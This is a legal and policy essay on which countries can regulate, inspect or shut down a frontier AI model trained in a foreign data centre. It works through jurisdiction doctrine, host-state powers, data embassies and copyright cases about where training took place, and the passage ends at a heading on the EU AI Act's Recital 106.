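# Whose law governs a frontier AI model trained in a foreign data centre

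## Which states are involved, and what entitles each to act?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer, the company that trains the model and decides how to release it, needs a very large number of specialised chips. It often rents them from another company, the operator, which runs the data centre. Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and customers on other continents can use it over the internet without having a copy.

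Each of these steps can happen in a different country. Every company involved has a home state, where it is registered or headquartered. The data centre stands in a host state, and people use the model in any number of market states. Several of these governments may want to impose safety rules on the same model. Determining whose law governs it therefore means asking separately whether a state's law, by its terms, covers the model and whether that state can enforce it.

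### One model, four countries

In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Nvidia computing systems in Malaysia. The systems would hold roughly 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance meant to use them for AI research outside China and to serve its customers worldwide. John Law (2026), in *ByteDance Gains Access To NVIDIA Blackwell-Powered AI Chips*, places Aolani in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani operates under a Cayman Islands holding structure, which could give it a second home state.

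The plan may have changed, because in November 2026 the United States announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. It is still a useful example because it involves a developer from China, an operator from Singapore, a data centre in Malaysia and users nearly everywhere.

Suppose ByteDance trains a frontier model on this cluster under an ordinary rental contract. The weights are then stored on Aolani's machines in Malaysia. ByteDance holds the passwords and encryption keys, and very likely a second copy of the weights somewhere else. It also employs the engineers who understand the model and runs the accounts through which customers use it. Aolani controls the servers and can suspend the rental account. The electricity, cooling, network cables and on-shift technicians are also in Malaysia. Users control only their own prompts and payments.

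Sometimes yet another company manages the building itself. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that Nscale, a British firm that rents out AI computing power, is building a data centre at Narvik in Norway, with the American developer OpenAI as a customer. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* (2026) adds that a joint venture between Nscale and a regional energy group, Nordkraft, will manage the facilities. An inspector may therefore have to deal with one company about access to the building and another about the servers.

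### Four things a state might want

A government worried about the ByteDance model could ask for records, an audit, a change in safety measures or a shutdown. Different people would have to act on these requests.

The mildest demand a state can make is for records. ByteDance has the training logs, the test results and any incident reports. Aolani has less detailed records, which show who rented which machines, for how long, and how heavily they were used. Aolani's records might be enough for a regulator checking whether a training run crossed a legal size threshold, but a regulator who wants to know how the model answered questions about making a pathogen needs ByteDance's.

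An audit or evaluation requires access to the model. Anyone with a customer account can query the released version, but testers who want to try the model before release, run it without its safety filters, or interview the people who built it need the developer's cooperation.

Changing the safety measures depends even more on ByteDance, because only its engineers can sensibly retrain the model to refuse certain kinds of requests. Protecting the weights from theft requires both companies, since ByteDance sets the passwords and the data centre operator controls physical access.

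Shutdown is physically the easiest order to carry out. Aolani can close the account, or somebody on site can cut the power, but either step stops only one cluster. ByteDance would lose the work done since it last saved a copy, and could then load that copy onto machines in another country. A state that wants the model out of service everywhere needs the developer to act, and even the developer cannot recall weights it has already published.

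People who design AI rules have taken a good deal of interest in operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier proposals to suggest that operators could keep records, verify what developers promise about their use of computing power, and enforce regulations. These measures give a state real influence over the use of the machines, but to regulate how the model responds to users, the state has to go to the developer.

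### Making rules, judging cases and using force

International lawyers divide a state's authority into three kinds. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) quotes its definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law to someone, usually through a court or tribunal. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. A parliament that requires outside testing of frontier models is prescribing. A court that finds ByteDance in breach and fines it is adjudicating. The state is enforcing when police seize the company's hard drives or a bailiff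 takes money from its bank account.

The distinction owes much to a dispute over a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit and sank a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, a French lieutenant called Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

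France argued that Turkey had to point to some rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it was enough if no rule forbade it. The judges sided with Turkey in 1927. They wrote that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some special rule permits it. Inside its own territory, however, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws to events abroad. Turkey had an especially good claim because the collision took effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish soil.

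If the *Lotus* had turned round and made for Marseille, Turkey would have had the same right to apply its law to Lieutenant Demons, but it could not have enforced that law while he was in France. This limit was written into the article of the Turkish penal code on which, according to France, the criminal court relied. The article covered foreigners who harmed Turkish subjects abroad only if Turkey arrested them on its own territory. A foreign AI developer that never sends staff or money to a country is similarly beyond the reach of that country's enforcement, even if the country has the right to apply its law.

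The first half of the judgment has held up better than the second. According to *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) by Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, who drafted the Restatement's sections on jurisdiction, enforcement remains strictly territorial (section 432). But the freedom to prescribe has narrowed since 1927, because a state now needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates (section 407).

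On adjudication, Dodge and his co-authors find that customary international law sets no limit on whom a court may summon, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states. French courts, for instance, will hear a case because the plaintiff is French. Other states do not protest that this is illegal, but they decline to recognise the judgment. Ryngaert is less sure that custom is so permissive, but the practical result for AI is the same on either view. A French user might well get a judgment at home against a developer with no presence in France, and then find that no court elsewhere will enforce it.

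### The grounds for making rules

A genuine connection usually rests on one of six recognised grounds. Four are relevant to routine AI safety rules, while the nationality of the victim and universal jurisdiction over certain crimes have little bearing on them.

Territory is the plainest basis for jurisdiction. Malaysia may apply its law to persons, property and conduct in Malaysia, so it could require anyone running a large training job there to keep a log of security incidents, and the rule would bind ByteDance as much as a Malaysian firm. Ryngaert points out that some territorial links may be too weak to justify jurisdiction, and asks whether clearing a payment in dollars through an American bank gives the United States a genuine connection to the deal. The same question might arise for a state that a developer's data only passes through, or one that houses a forgotten backup.

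A state can regulate its own companies when they operate abroad. China could make ByteDance register a model with the authorities whether the company trained it in Beijing or in Malaysia, and Singapore could make Aolani check who its customers are at a site across the border. This gives some states extensive power abroad, since Richardson and colleagues estimate that American companies operate nearly half of all data centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. Because this power depends on a company's nationality, it also matters whether the company has a Cayman Islands holding company.

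The effects ground covers foreign conduct that has a "substantial effect" within the state's territory, a phrase from the Restatement quoted in *Territorial Principle*, an open casebook page on H2O. If criminals used the ByteDance model to break into hospital computers in Germany, Germany could apply its rules to design choices that ByteDance made in Beijing, for much the same reason that Turkey could apply its law to conduct on the bridge of a French ship. The dispute would be over whether the effect was "substantial". A disabled hospital network surely qualifies, but one curious user in Hamburg probably does not. A market state does not always need this ground, because selling access to people in Germany is arguably conduct in Germany. The EU's AI Act takes roughly that approach by tying most of its duties on models to when a developer first offers one in the Union.

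Protection of the state is the narrowest of the four and the easiest to stretch. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the 1987 predecessor of the current text, limited it to foreigners' conduct abroad "directed against the security of the state" or a few other state interests. This clearly covers a foreign group that trains a model to penetrate a country's military networks.

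The American rule of November 2026 is much harder to match to a basis for jurisdiction. According to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* (2026), the Beijing developer Moonshot AI dropped a plan to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre in the same week that Washington announced the rule. A Chinese company renting machines in Indonesia is neither an American national nor acting on American soil. If the justification is security, the rule's defenders must explain how training a commercial model is directed against the United States and not merely unwelcome there. Washington may prefer to base its claim on the chips' American origin, which is a different kind of connection and is also disputed.

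These grounds permit a state to act but do not require it to. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经) on the risks of renting computing power in South-East Asia, explained that such rentals mostly broke no American rule at the time, because the export regulations centred on physical goods crossing borders.

When American courts interpret a federal statute, they presume that it applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this presumption to reject a suit by Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia and alleged deception in Florida. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) traces the later cases. Under *RJR Nabisco* (2016), courts first look for a clear sign that the statute applies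 abroad. If there is none, they ask whether the conduct relevant to the statute's "focus" took place in the United States. Since *Abitron* (2023), harm felt in the United States is not enough without relevant conduct there too. A federal AI safety statute that did not specify its geographic reach might therefore not cover a training run in Malaysia, even though international law would have let Congress regulate it.

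### Many lawmakers, one front door

On these grounds, Malaysia, China, Singapore and Germany can all be entitled to make rules for the same model at the same time, and nothing in the list ranks their claims. The 1987 Restatement tried to resolve such conflicts by requiring a state with a valid ground to hold back where regulating would be unreasonable, given the other states concerned. The 2018 version concluded that states do not behave as if international law requires this case-by-case weighing. It kept reasonableness only as a way for American courts to interpret American statutes, as a matter of comity, the respect that courts show to foreign law and foreign state interests. Ryngaert agrees about state practice, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the idea in a 1988 competition case. He thinks broader principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality, may still rule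 out the worst excesses. Even if they do, ByteDance could not use them to decide which state's testing standard to follow when two conflict.

Enforcement is different, because international law reserves it to the state on whose territory it takes place. Only Malaysia can send officers into the Malaysian data centre. If Chinese or German police entered to seize the servers without Malaysia's consent, they would break the rule set out in the *Lotus* judgment, even if the law they were enforcing was valid. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) makes the same point about computing infrastructure in general: a state may write laws for machines abroad, but enforcing them is difficult and other states may contest it.

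Only Malaysia can enforce its law inside the data centre, but other states can act against companies and assets in their own territory. ByteDance has its headquarters in China. If Chinese officials order it to take the model down, an engineer in Beijing can stop the Malaysian servers from answering customers, and no Chinese officer has to leave China. Singapore can act against Aolani, which is based there. A market state can act against whatever the developer keeps locally, such as an office, a bank account or unpaid invoices.

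Most countries have to rely on grounds other than the data centre's location. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six of the largest cloud companies in October 2023 and found data centres offering the kind of chips used for AI in only 30 countries. The count left out private clusters and is now three years old, so the number will have grown, but officials in a state with no such site still have no server room they can enter on their own territory.

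## What can the country hosting the data centre order?

If the Malaysian government decided that the ByteDance model was dangerous, its police could enter the data centre, which no other state's officers may do without Malaysia's consent. Of all the governments involved, the host state is therefore the best placed to stop a single training run quickly. Its other powers are less useful than they look, partly because legislators wrote them to deal with burglaries, blackouts and floods.

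### Entry, permits and emergencies

Police can search a data centre much as they would search any other building. In England and Wales, section 8 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a magistrate issue a warrant where there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a serious offence and that the evidence is inside. Officers can then seize hardware. In Malaysia, section 116B of the Criminal Procedure Code also entitles an inspector conducting a search to passwords and decryption codes. Norwegian police can order anyone who deals with a computer system to help them get into it.

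All these powers require a suspected crime. If no law makes it an offence to train a model without proper testing, the magistrate has no grounds to issue a warrant, however alarming the model is. The police might still get a warrant if they suspect that the chips were smuggled or that taxes went unpaid.

A government can use permits even when no one has committed a crime, but they give it most of its influence before the data centre opens. An English council can attach conditions to planning permission only if they serve a planning purpose, which rules out conditions about what an AI model may do. It can revoke permission for a building only before the building is finished, and it may have to pay compensation. The Malaysian state of Johor vets proposed data centres mainly for their use of water and electricity. Norway has come closer to regulating what the machines compute. In June 2025 its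 government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centres that run the most power-intensive kinds of cryptocurrency mining. The aim was to save electricity, but a host country could restrict large training runs in a similar way.

Critical-infrastructure laws are meant to keep the servers running. Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires organisations that run designated critical systems to assess their risks, commission audits and report incidents. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, and Norway has required data-centre operators to register with its communications authority since 2025. An auditor inspecting Aolani under the Malaysian act would check whether hackers could get into the cluster, but would have no reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

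The remaining powers, for national security and emergencies, are much broader. Section 2-5 of Norway's Security Act lets the cabinet stop an activity that poses more than an insignificant risk to national security interests, even if the activity is otherwise legal. The government used it in 2021 to block the sale of Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled group. Of the British, Malaysian and Norwegian powers, Section 2-5 is the best suited to stopping a dangerous training run.

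In Britain, ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or much sooner if Parliament does not approve them. In Malaysia, an emergency ordinance made in January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, similarly let the authorities take temporary possession of buildings and movable property. A government could probably use powers like these against a data centre in a crisis, but they are a poor basis for routine supervision because ministers have to show an emergency first.

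### Few rules on training itself

None of these statutes mentions training an AI model, and Britain, Norway and Malaysia do not appear to have any others that require a licence for a training run. The closest precedents are American, and none is in force. One was President Biden's order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report plans to train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

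California's legislature went further in 2024 with the bill SB 1047. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down, and operators of big clusters would have needed the ability to cut off customers training such models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without those two requirements.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI regulate training data, but only for services offered to the public in China, wherever the servers are. The EU's AI Act excludes most development work done before a model reaches the market.

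Malaysia could fill this gap at any time by passing an act that requires an outside safety test before any training run above a set size. The act would bind ByteDance and Aolani from the day it took effect. The obstacle is commercial, since the next customer might choose Indonesia instead.

### What the officers would find

Even with a warrant and access to the servers, police may not be able to copy the model's weights. The files on the disks are probably encrypted. The chips have to work on decrypted numbers, so a skilled team with Aolani's help might be able to copy the weights from a running machine. But recent Nvidia chips, including the B200s in the Malaysian plan, offer confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's owner even while the chip is processing it. If ByteDance has switched this on, Aolani may be unable to help.

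Cutting the power erases the machines' working memory and leaves investigators with only the encrypted disks. Officials may therefore have to choose between stopping the model and reading it.

The host country's authorities can demand the encryption keys, but ByteDance holds them, not Aolani, and the engineers who control them may be out of reach in Beijing. An employee in the host country is more exposed. Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, someone who has a key and refuses a lawful demand for it can go to prison for up to two years, or five in a national security case.

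Once the weights were decrypted, Malaysia would still need to find out whether the model was safe. The 36,000 chips it had just seized would be plenty to run the model, but it would also need people who know how to test for dangerous abilities, and few governments employ many of them. Britain is better placed than most because staff at its AI Security Institute test frontier models.

The host's other difficulty is that someone could copy the model abroad in less time than it takes to get most warrants. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 27 minutes.

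Losing the cluster would still hurt ByteDance. A developer halfway through a training run may have no comparable machines to move to, especially if it is Chinese, because American export controls restrict its access to the best chips. Malaysia could threaten to close the data centre to get things it cannot seize, such as the test results or an agreement to let outside experts examine the model. This bargaining power is probably worth more to a host than the servers are. It is greatest in the middle of a run and fades once the developer has a finished copy somewhere else.

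### The price of taking the machines

A host country that seizes foreign property may have to pay for it. Under many investment treaties, a company from one member state can take another to arbitration without going through its own government. Aolani, as a Singapore company, might rely on the ASEAN Comprehensive Investment Agreement of 2009, which covers both Singapore and Malaysia. The agreement allows a state to expropriate an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, by due process and on payment of prompt, adequate and effective compensation.

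Malaysia would have some defences. The agreement lets it deny protection to a company that outsiders own or control and that does no substantive business in Singapore, so Aolani's reported Cayman Islands holding structure could matter a good deal. ByteDance would have a harder time than Aolani because it only rents the machines and would first have to persuade a tribunal that a rental contract counts as an investment.

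A general safety rule costs the host much less than a seizure. Under an annex to the ASEAN agreement, non-discriminatory measures to protect public welfare, including safety, are not indirect expropriation. This helps a state whose regulations reduce an investment's value, but not one that takes the property outright. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), a tribunal applied similar reasoning under a different treaty and rejected a tobacco company's claim over strict packaging rules. But a state can still end up paying when it regulates. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations early, the Swedish company Vattenfall began an arbitration, which it dropped in 2021 in a settlement that paid it about €1.4 billion.

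No tribunal seems to have decided a case about an AI data centre closed for safety reasons. The parties would probably argue about whether the government had evidence of danger and whether it treated other companies' clusters the same way. Even a short closure would be worth suing over, because the hardware costs roughly $2.5 billion, or about $1.4 million a day if it lasts five years. But arbitrators usually award money and seldom order a state to return a building, so a sufficiently worried government can close the data centre first and dispute the compensation later.

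Host countries also limit their own powers by contract, for instance by promising an investor stable taxes or regulations for a number of years. Agreements between governments can matter more. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. It builds on a technology framework between the two governments, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first one-gigawatt data centre is meant to satisfy "robust US security standards", according to another Department of Commerce text, and a joint working group is to monitor progress. The UAE's police can still enter the site, but if they seized a server, the UAE would have to explain the seizure to the US government, which also attaches conditions to the export of the chips.

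### Data embassies

Some hosts go further and agree in advance that foreign law will govern what is on the servers. Such a site is usually called a data embassy. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg, after cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out its banks and government websites. It wanted a copy of its essential records somewhere safe, and it did not trust ordinary diplomatic law to protect the servers. Laura Kask, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, explained that Estonia did not want to be the first to test that protection in court.

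The two countries therefore signed a separate agreement on 20 June 2017. Its text is in the bill to approve it, Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017). The premises are "inviolable", so Luxembourg's officials cannot search them or enter without Estonia's approval. In a fire or similar emergency they may presume that approval. The equipment is immune from legal process, and the data count as Estonian state archives. Either country can end the agreement by giving 24 months' notice.

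Under its agreement with Estonia, Luxembourg has given up most of its power to enforce its law inside the data centre room, but the room remains Luxembourg territory. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, therefore overstated the deal when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented by Luxembourg law, and disputes go to three arbitrators. The government's explanatory note to the Luxembourg bill states that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that working there gives no one immunity.

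The agreement covers only the Estonian state's own data and systems, so a private developer could not use it to protect a training run. If the Estonian government itself trained a model there, Luxembourg could object that this was outside the agreement's purpose, but it would have to take the objection to arbitration and could not send inspectors.

#### Bahrain's open offer

Bahrain offers companies something similar under *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (English translation by Bahrain's Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission), its law on cloud services for foreign customers. The law applies only to states and data centres that the cabinet has designated. For a customer from a designated state, that state's courts, authorities and laws have exclusive jurisdiction over "customer content". Those courts and authorities can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve the content, and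 Bahrain's authorities must enforce a final order if asked.

The definition of content includes "computational results" that a customer obtains by using the service. The weights produced by a training run seem to fit that description, although the drafters in 2018 probably did not have them in mind. If ByteDance rented a cluster in Bahrain through a Singapore subsidiary, and the cabinet had designated Singapore, Singapore's courts would have jurisdiction over the weights. If the parent company signed the contract instead, and the cabinet had designated China, China's courts would have jurisdiction. A developer with subsidiaries in several designated states could therefore choose which state has jurisdiction by choosing which subsidiary signs the contract.

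Bahrain keeps some authority over these data centres. The foreign state's exclusive jurisdiction covers content, and the decree does not make the building inviolable or exempt the machines and electricity supply from local law. The provider must notify the Attorney General of every foreign order and send him a copy. The cabinet can also remove a state or data centre from the list, but the decree continues to apply to it for another 120 days, which is enough time to finish some training runs and to move the weights.

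#### The Saudi draft

Saudi Arabia published the most elaborate scheme, a draft Global AI Hub Law, for consultation on 14 April 2025. The draft is about data centres, and AI appears only in its title, as O'Connell (2025) points out in *KSA*. It would create three kinds of "hub", each a data centre or a separate part of one. A "guest country" is a state that has signed a bilateral agreement with the Kingdom, whereas a "designated foreign state" needs only Saudi approval (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). The details in the table come from these two commentaries and two by other law firms, Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

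| Hub | Whose law | Whose courts | What Saudi Arabia keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private: for a foreign government's sole use | The guest country's | Presumably the guest country's, as the bilateral agreement provides | Entry in a fire or national emergency; power to terminate |
| Extended: an approved operator runs it | The guest country's | Presumably the same | Saudi law over the operator outside the hub, unless exempted; emergency entry, unless otherwise agreed; power to terminate |
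| Virtual: a Saudi-based provider serves foreign customers | For customer content, that of the designated state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | That state's, exclusively | Power to act against harmful hosting or processing; power to terminate, with 120 days' run-off |

The extended hub is the obvious choice for a frontier developer, but it is also the least clearly defined type of hub. Clyde & Co describe a site where an operator hosts material for itself or its subscribers. O'Connell describes one where the operator looks after a guest country's data, which would make it far less useful to a private company. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) supports the first reading, but finds the wording unclear on whether extended hubs would get the same immunities as private hubs.

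The most interesting clause for AI safety concerns virtual hubs. As Pinsent Masons quote it, Saudi Arabia could act if it "reasonably considers" that hosting or processing content could be a harmful act against the Kingdom "or any other state". Training a model to break into another country's power grid would surely qualify. The clause is much less certain to cover a general-purpose model with some dangerous abilities, and the Saudi authorities would be the first to decide. The cabinet could also end any of the three arrangements to protect national security.

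Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons suggests that such hubs could allow EU rules, including the AI Act, to apply inside Saudi Arabia. That would be convenient for a European bank storing customer records, but it would do less for the supervision of a training run, because the Act leaves out much pre-market work. If a host hands its authority to another state, that state may also have no rules on training.

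Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the hub law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* records that it had not, and Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, still called it a draft on 27 August 2026. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists many new Saudi AI policies up to July, but not the hub law. The Kingdom may feel less need for it now. In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that analysts had seen the draft as a way to obtain restricted American chips, and that Nvidia had just agreed to supply 18,000 of them without it.

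#### The UAE's agreements

The UAE has announced data embassies with two European countries, but the published texts contain very little legal detail. Its agreement with France dates from February 2025. Mohamed bin Zayed's *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025), an account on the Emirati president's website, lists "Virtual Data Embassies" in both countries among several projects to explore. It does not specify whose law or courts would apply, or which powers either host would keep.

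The Italian arrangement is vaguer still. According to Economy Middle East's *UAE, Italy ink 3 investment memoranda*, the two countries will "explore the creation" of data embassies on each other's territory. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement* (2025) does not use the term, but refers to a letter of intent on data centres signed by two Emirati companies, MGX and G42, and the Italian energy company ENI. Until the governments publish something more definite, local law applies as usual to servers in the UAE, France and Italy.

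In January 2026, G42 tried to turn the idea into a product by launching a "Digital Embassies" framework, under which governments would settle questions of jurisdiction and authority between themselves at the outset (The National, 2026). Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes the framework as part of an effort to fill the company's enormous data centres. Nighat is sceptical of such arrangements, arguing that a guest government still depends on the host's stability and on American chips and software. She notes that no clause about governing law could have prevented the drone strikes that hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026.

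These agreements could also reduce what a host is able to find out. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a common framework for digital embassies in which the guest may use end-to-end encryption without giving keys to any intermediary, and the parties define and log the host's every request for access. Both are sensible protections for Estonia's land register. If they were applied to a frontier model, the host's officials could find out how much electricity the cluster was using, but very little about what the model was learning to do.

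## Does a court care where a model was trained?

Few host countries have rules on training, but nearly all have copyright law, and training a model involves extensive copying. The developer downloads billions of texts and images, stores them, cleans them and trains the model on them. Authors and publishers have sued developers over this copying in several countries, and some developers have replied that it happened in another country. Litigants have therefore argued most directly about the place of training in copyright cases.

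That reply can work because copyright is territorial. A photographer owns a separate copyright in each country, and someone who copies the picture in Virginia can infringe only the American one. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) starts from the rule that a court applies the law of the country whose protection the claimant relies on. Since that law covers only copying inside the country, whether the training was lawful depends on the law of the place where it happened. If ByteDance copied a German novelist's books onto the Malaysian cluster, Malaysian copyright law, not German law, would apply to those copies. The choice of country can change the result, because Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions for copying in order to analyse data, while American courts judge fair use case by case.

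A court may still be able to hear a claim about copying abroad. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed Lucasfilm to sue an English prop-maker in England for infringing its American copyright with replica Stormtrooper helmets. A claimant therefore needs both a court with authority over the defendant and a law that covers the copying.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England in January 2023. It alleged that Stability had used millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability is a London company, so the English court had authority over it. But Getty had difficulty showing that any of the copying had taken place in Britain.

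Stability tried to have the training claim thrown out early. In December 2023 the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, refused because evidence of some training in Britain might still emerge. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had accepted that it had no such evidence and dropped the claim. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* records that Getty's database rights claim depended on the same facts and fell too. The court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's photographs was lawful. The judge later had wording added to her order to make this clear, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

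Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which concerns people who trade in illegal copies rather than those who make them. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, it is unlawful to import or deal in an "article" that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Parliament had goods such as pirated records in mind, including those pressed abroad, so an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty applied this rule to the model, arguing that producing the weights in Britain would have infringed copyright, so bringing them into the country was unlawful wherever Stability had produced them (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

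The judgment of 4 November 2025 accepted part of this argument. The judge held that an article need not be a physical object, so a file of weights can be an article. But she also held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, so it must contain the work or have contained it at some point. Training on the photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs. Getty had not argued otherwise, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

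Getty won a small part of its trade-mark claim because early versions of the model sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks. Where the model was trained did not affect that claim, since the watermarks appeared on pictures generated for users in Britain.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement, which she called a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (quoted in Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and does not appear to have ruled yet.

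If Getty wins, a developer that trains in Virginia could be liable for offering its weights for download in Britain, and training abroad would be a much weaker defence. The ruling might not cover a model that customers can use only online, because the weights stay on a foreign server and nobody imports them.

A claimant might also overcome the fact that a model was trained abroad by proving that its weights do contain copies. One week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and so contained copies of them. On that reasoning, anyone who puts the weights on a German server makes a new copy of the lyrics in Germany. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich case was based on memorisation and Getty did not rely on it.

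### Toronto, Delhi and Luxembourg

Several Canadian news organisations, including the *Toronto Star* and the public broadcaster CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. They alleged that OpenAI had copied their articles, bypassed technical barriers on their websites and broken the sites' terms of use. OpenAI replied that it was a foreign company and had done the copying and training outside Canada. In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled that it could hear the case, partly because OpenAI did business with customers in the province.

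That ruling decided where the case could be heard, but not whether Canadian copyright law covers the training. The publishers may find this easier to argue than Getty did. In a 2004 case about music on the internet, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Copyright Act can apply to a transmission with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, even if the server is abroad. The publishers would still have to persuade a judge to extend that reasoning from sending music to training a model. No court appears to have decided this question in their case.

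The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. OpenAI objected to the court's jurisdiction because its servers were in the United States. The court said it would decide that objection, as well as whether storing ANI's material for training infringed copyright, whether using it in answers did, and whether either was fair use. It does not appear to have given judgment. The Indian Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue where it carries on business, which gives ANI a good argument that the court has jurisdiction. ANI would still need to show that the Act covers copying on American servers.

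*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers. A court near Budapest asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked whether training abroad lets Google escape copyright rules, according to Preiss (2026), in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, highlights an exchange in which Advocate General Maciej Szpunar asked Google where the training took place.

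In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the Court of Justice of the European Union decline to answer the questions about training. His advice is independent and does not bind the judges. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his two reasons. Nothing in the case shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and the special right the publisher relies on covers only the "online use" of press publications, which in his view does not include training.

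In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) also discusses training for completeness, including whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union. But he warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, the case will end without a ruling on foreign training.

Szpunar considers the chatbot's answers still at issue, and finds that the EU may regulate them without breaching the principle of territoriality. The example in the case is a Hungarian summary of an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar doubts this answer broke the law, and that the answer described a dolphin pool the article had never mentioned. Whether such an answer infringes depends on how closely it follows the article's wording and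 how the chatbot got access to the page. A developer cannot avoid that inquiry by training in another country. The judges have begun deliberating and will rule later.

A country's law may cover more of a model's answers if the service only has to be accessible there, rather than aimed at the country. The Court of Justice has usually preferred to ask whether a service is aimed at the country. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post about a case on an online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts, finds that the Advocate General seemed to favour accessibility. If the Court agreed, copyright owners might more easily enforce their rights against models trained outside the EU.

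### Recital 106 of the EU AI Act

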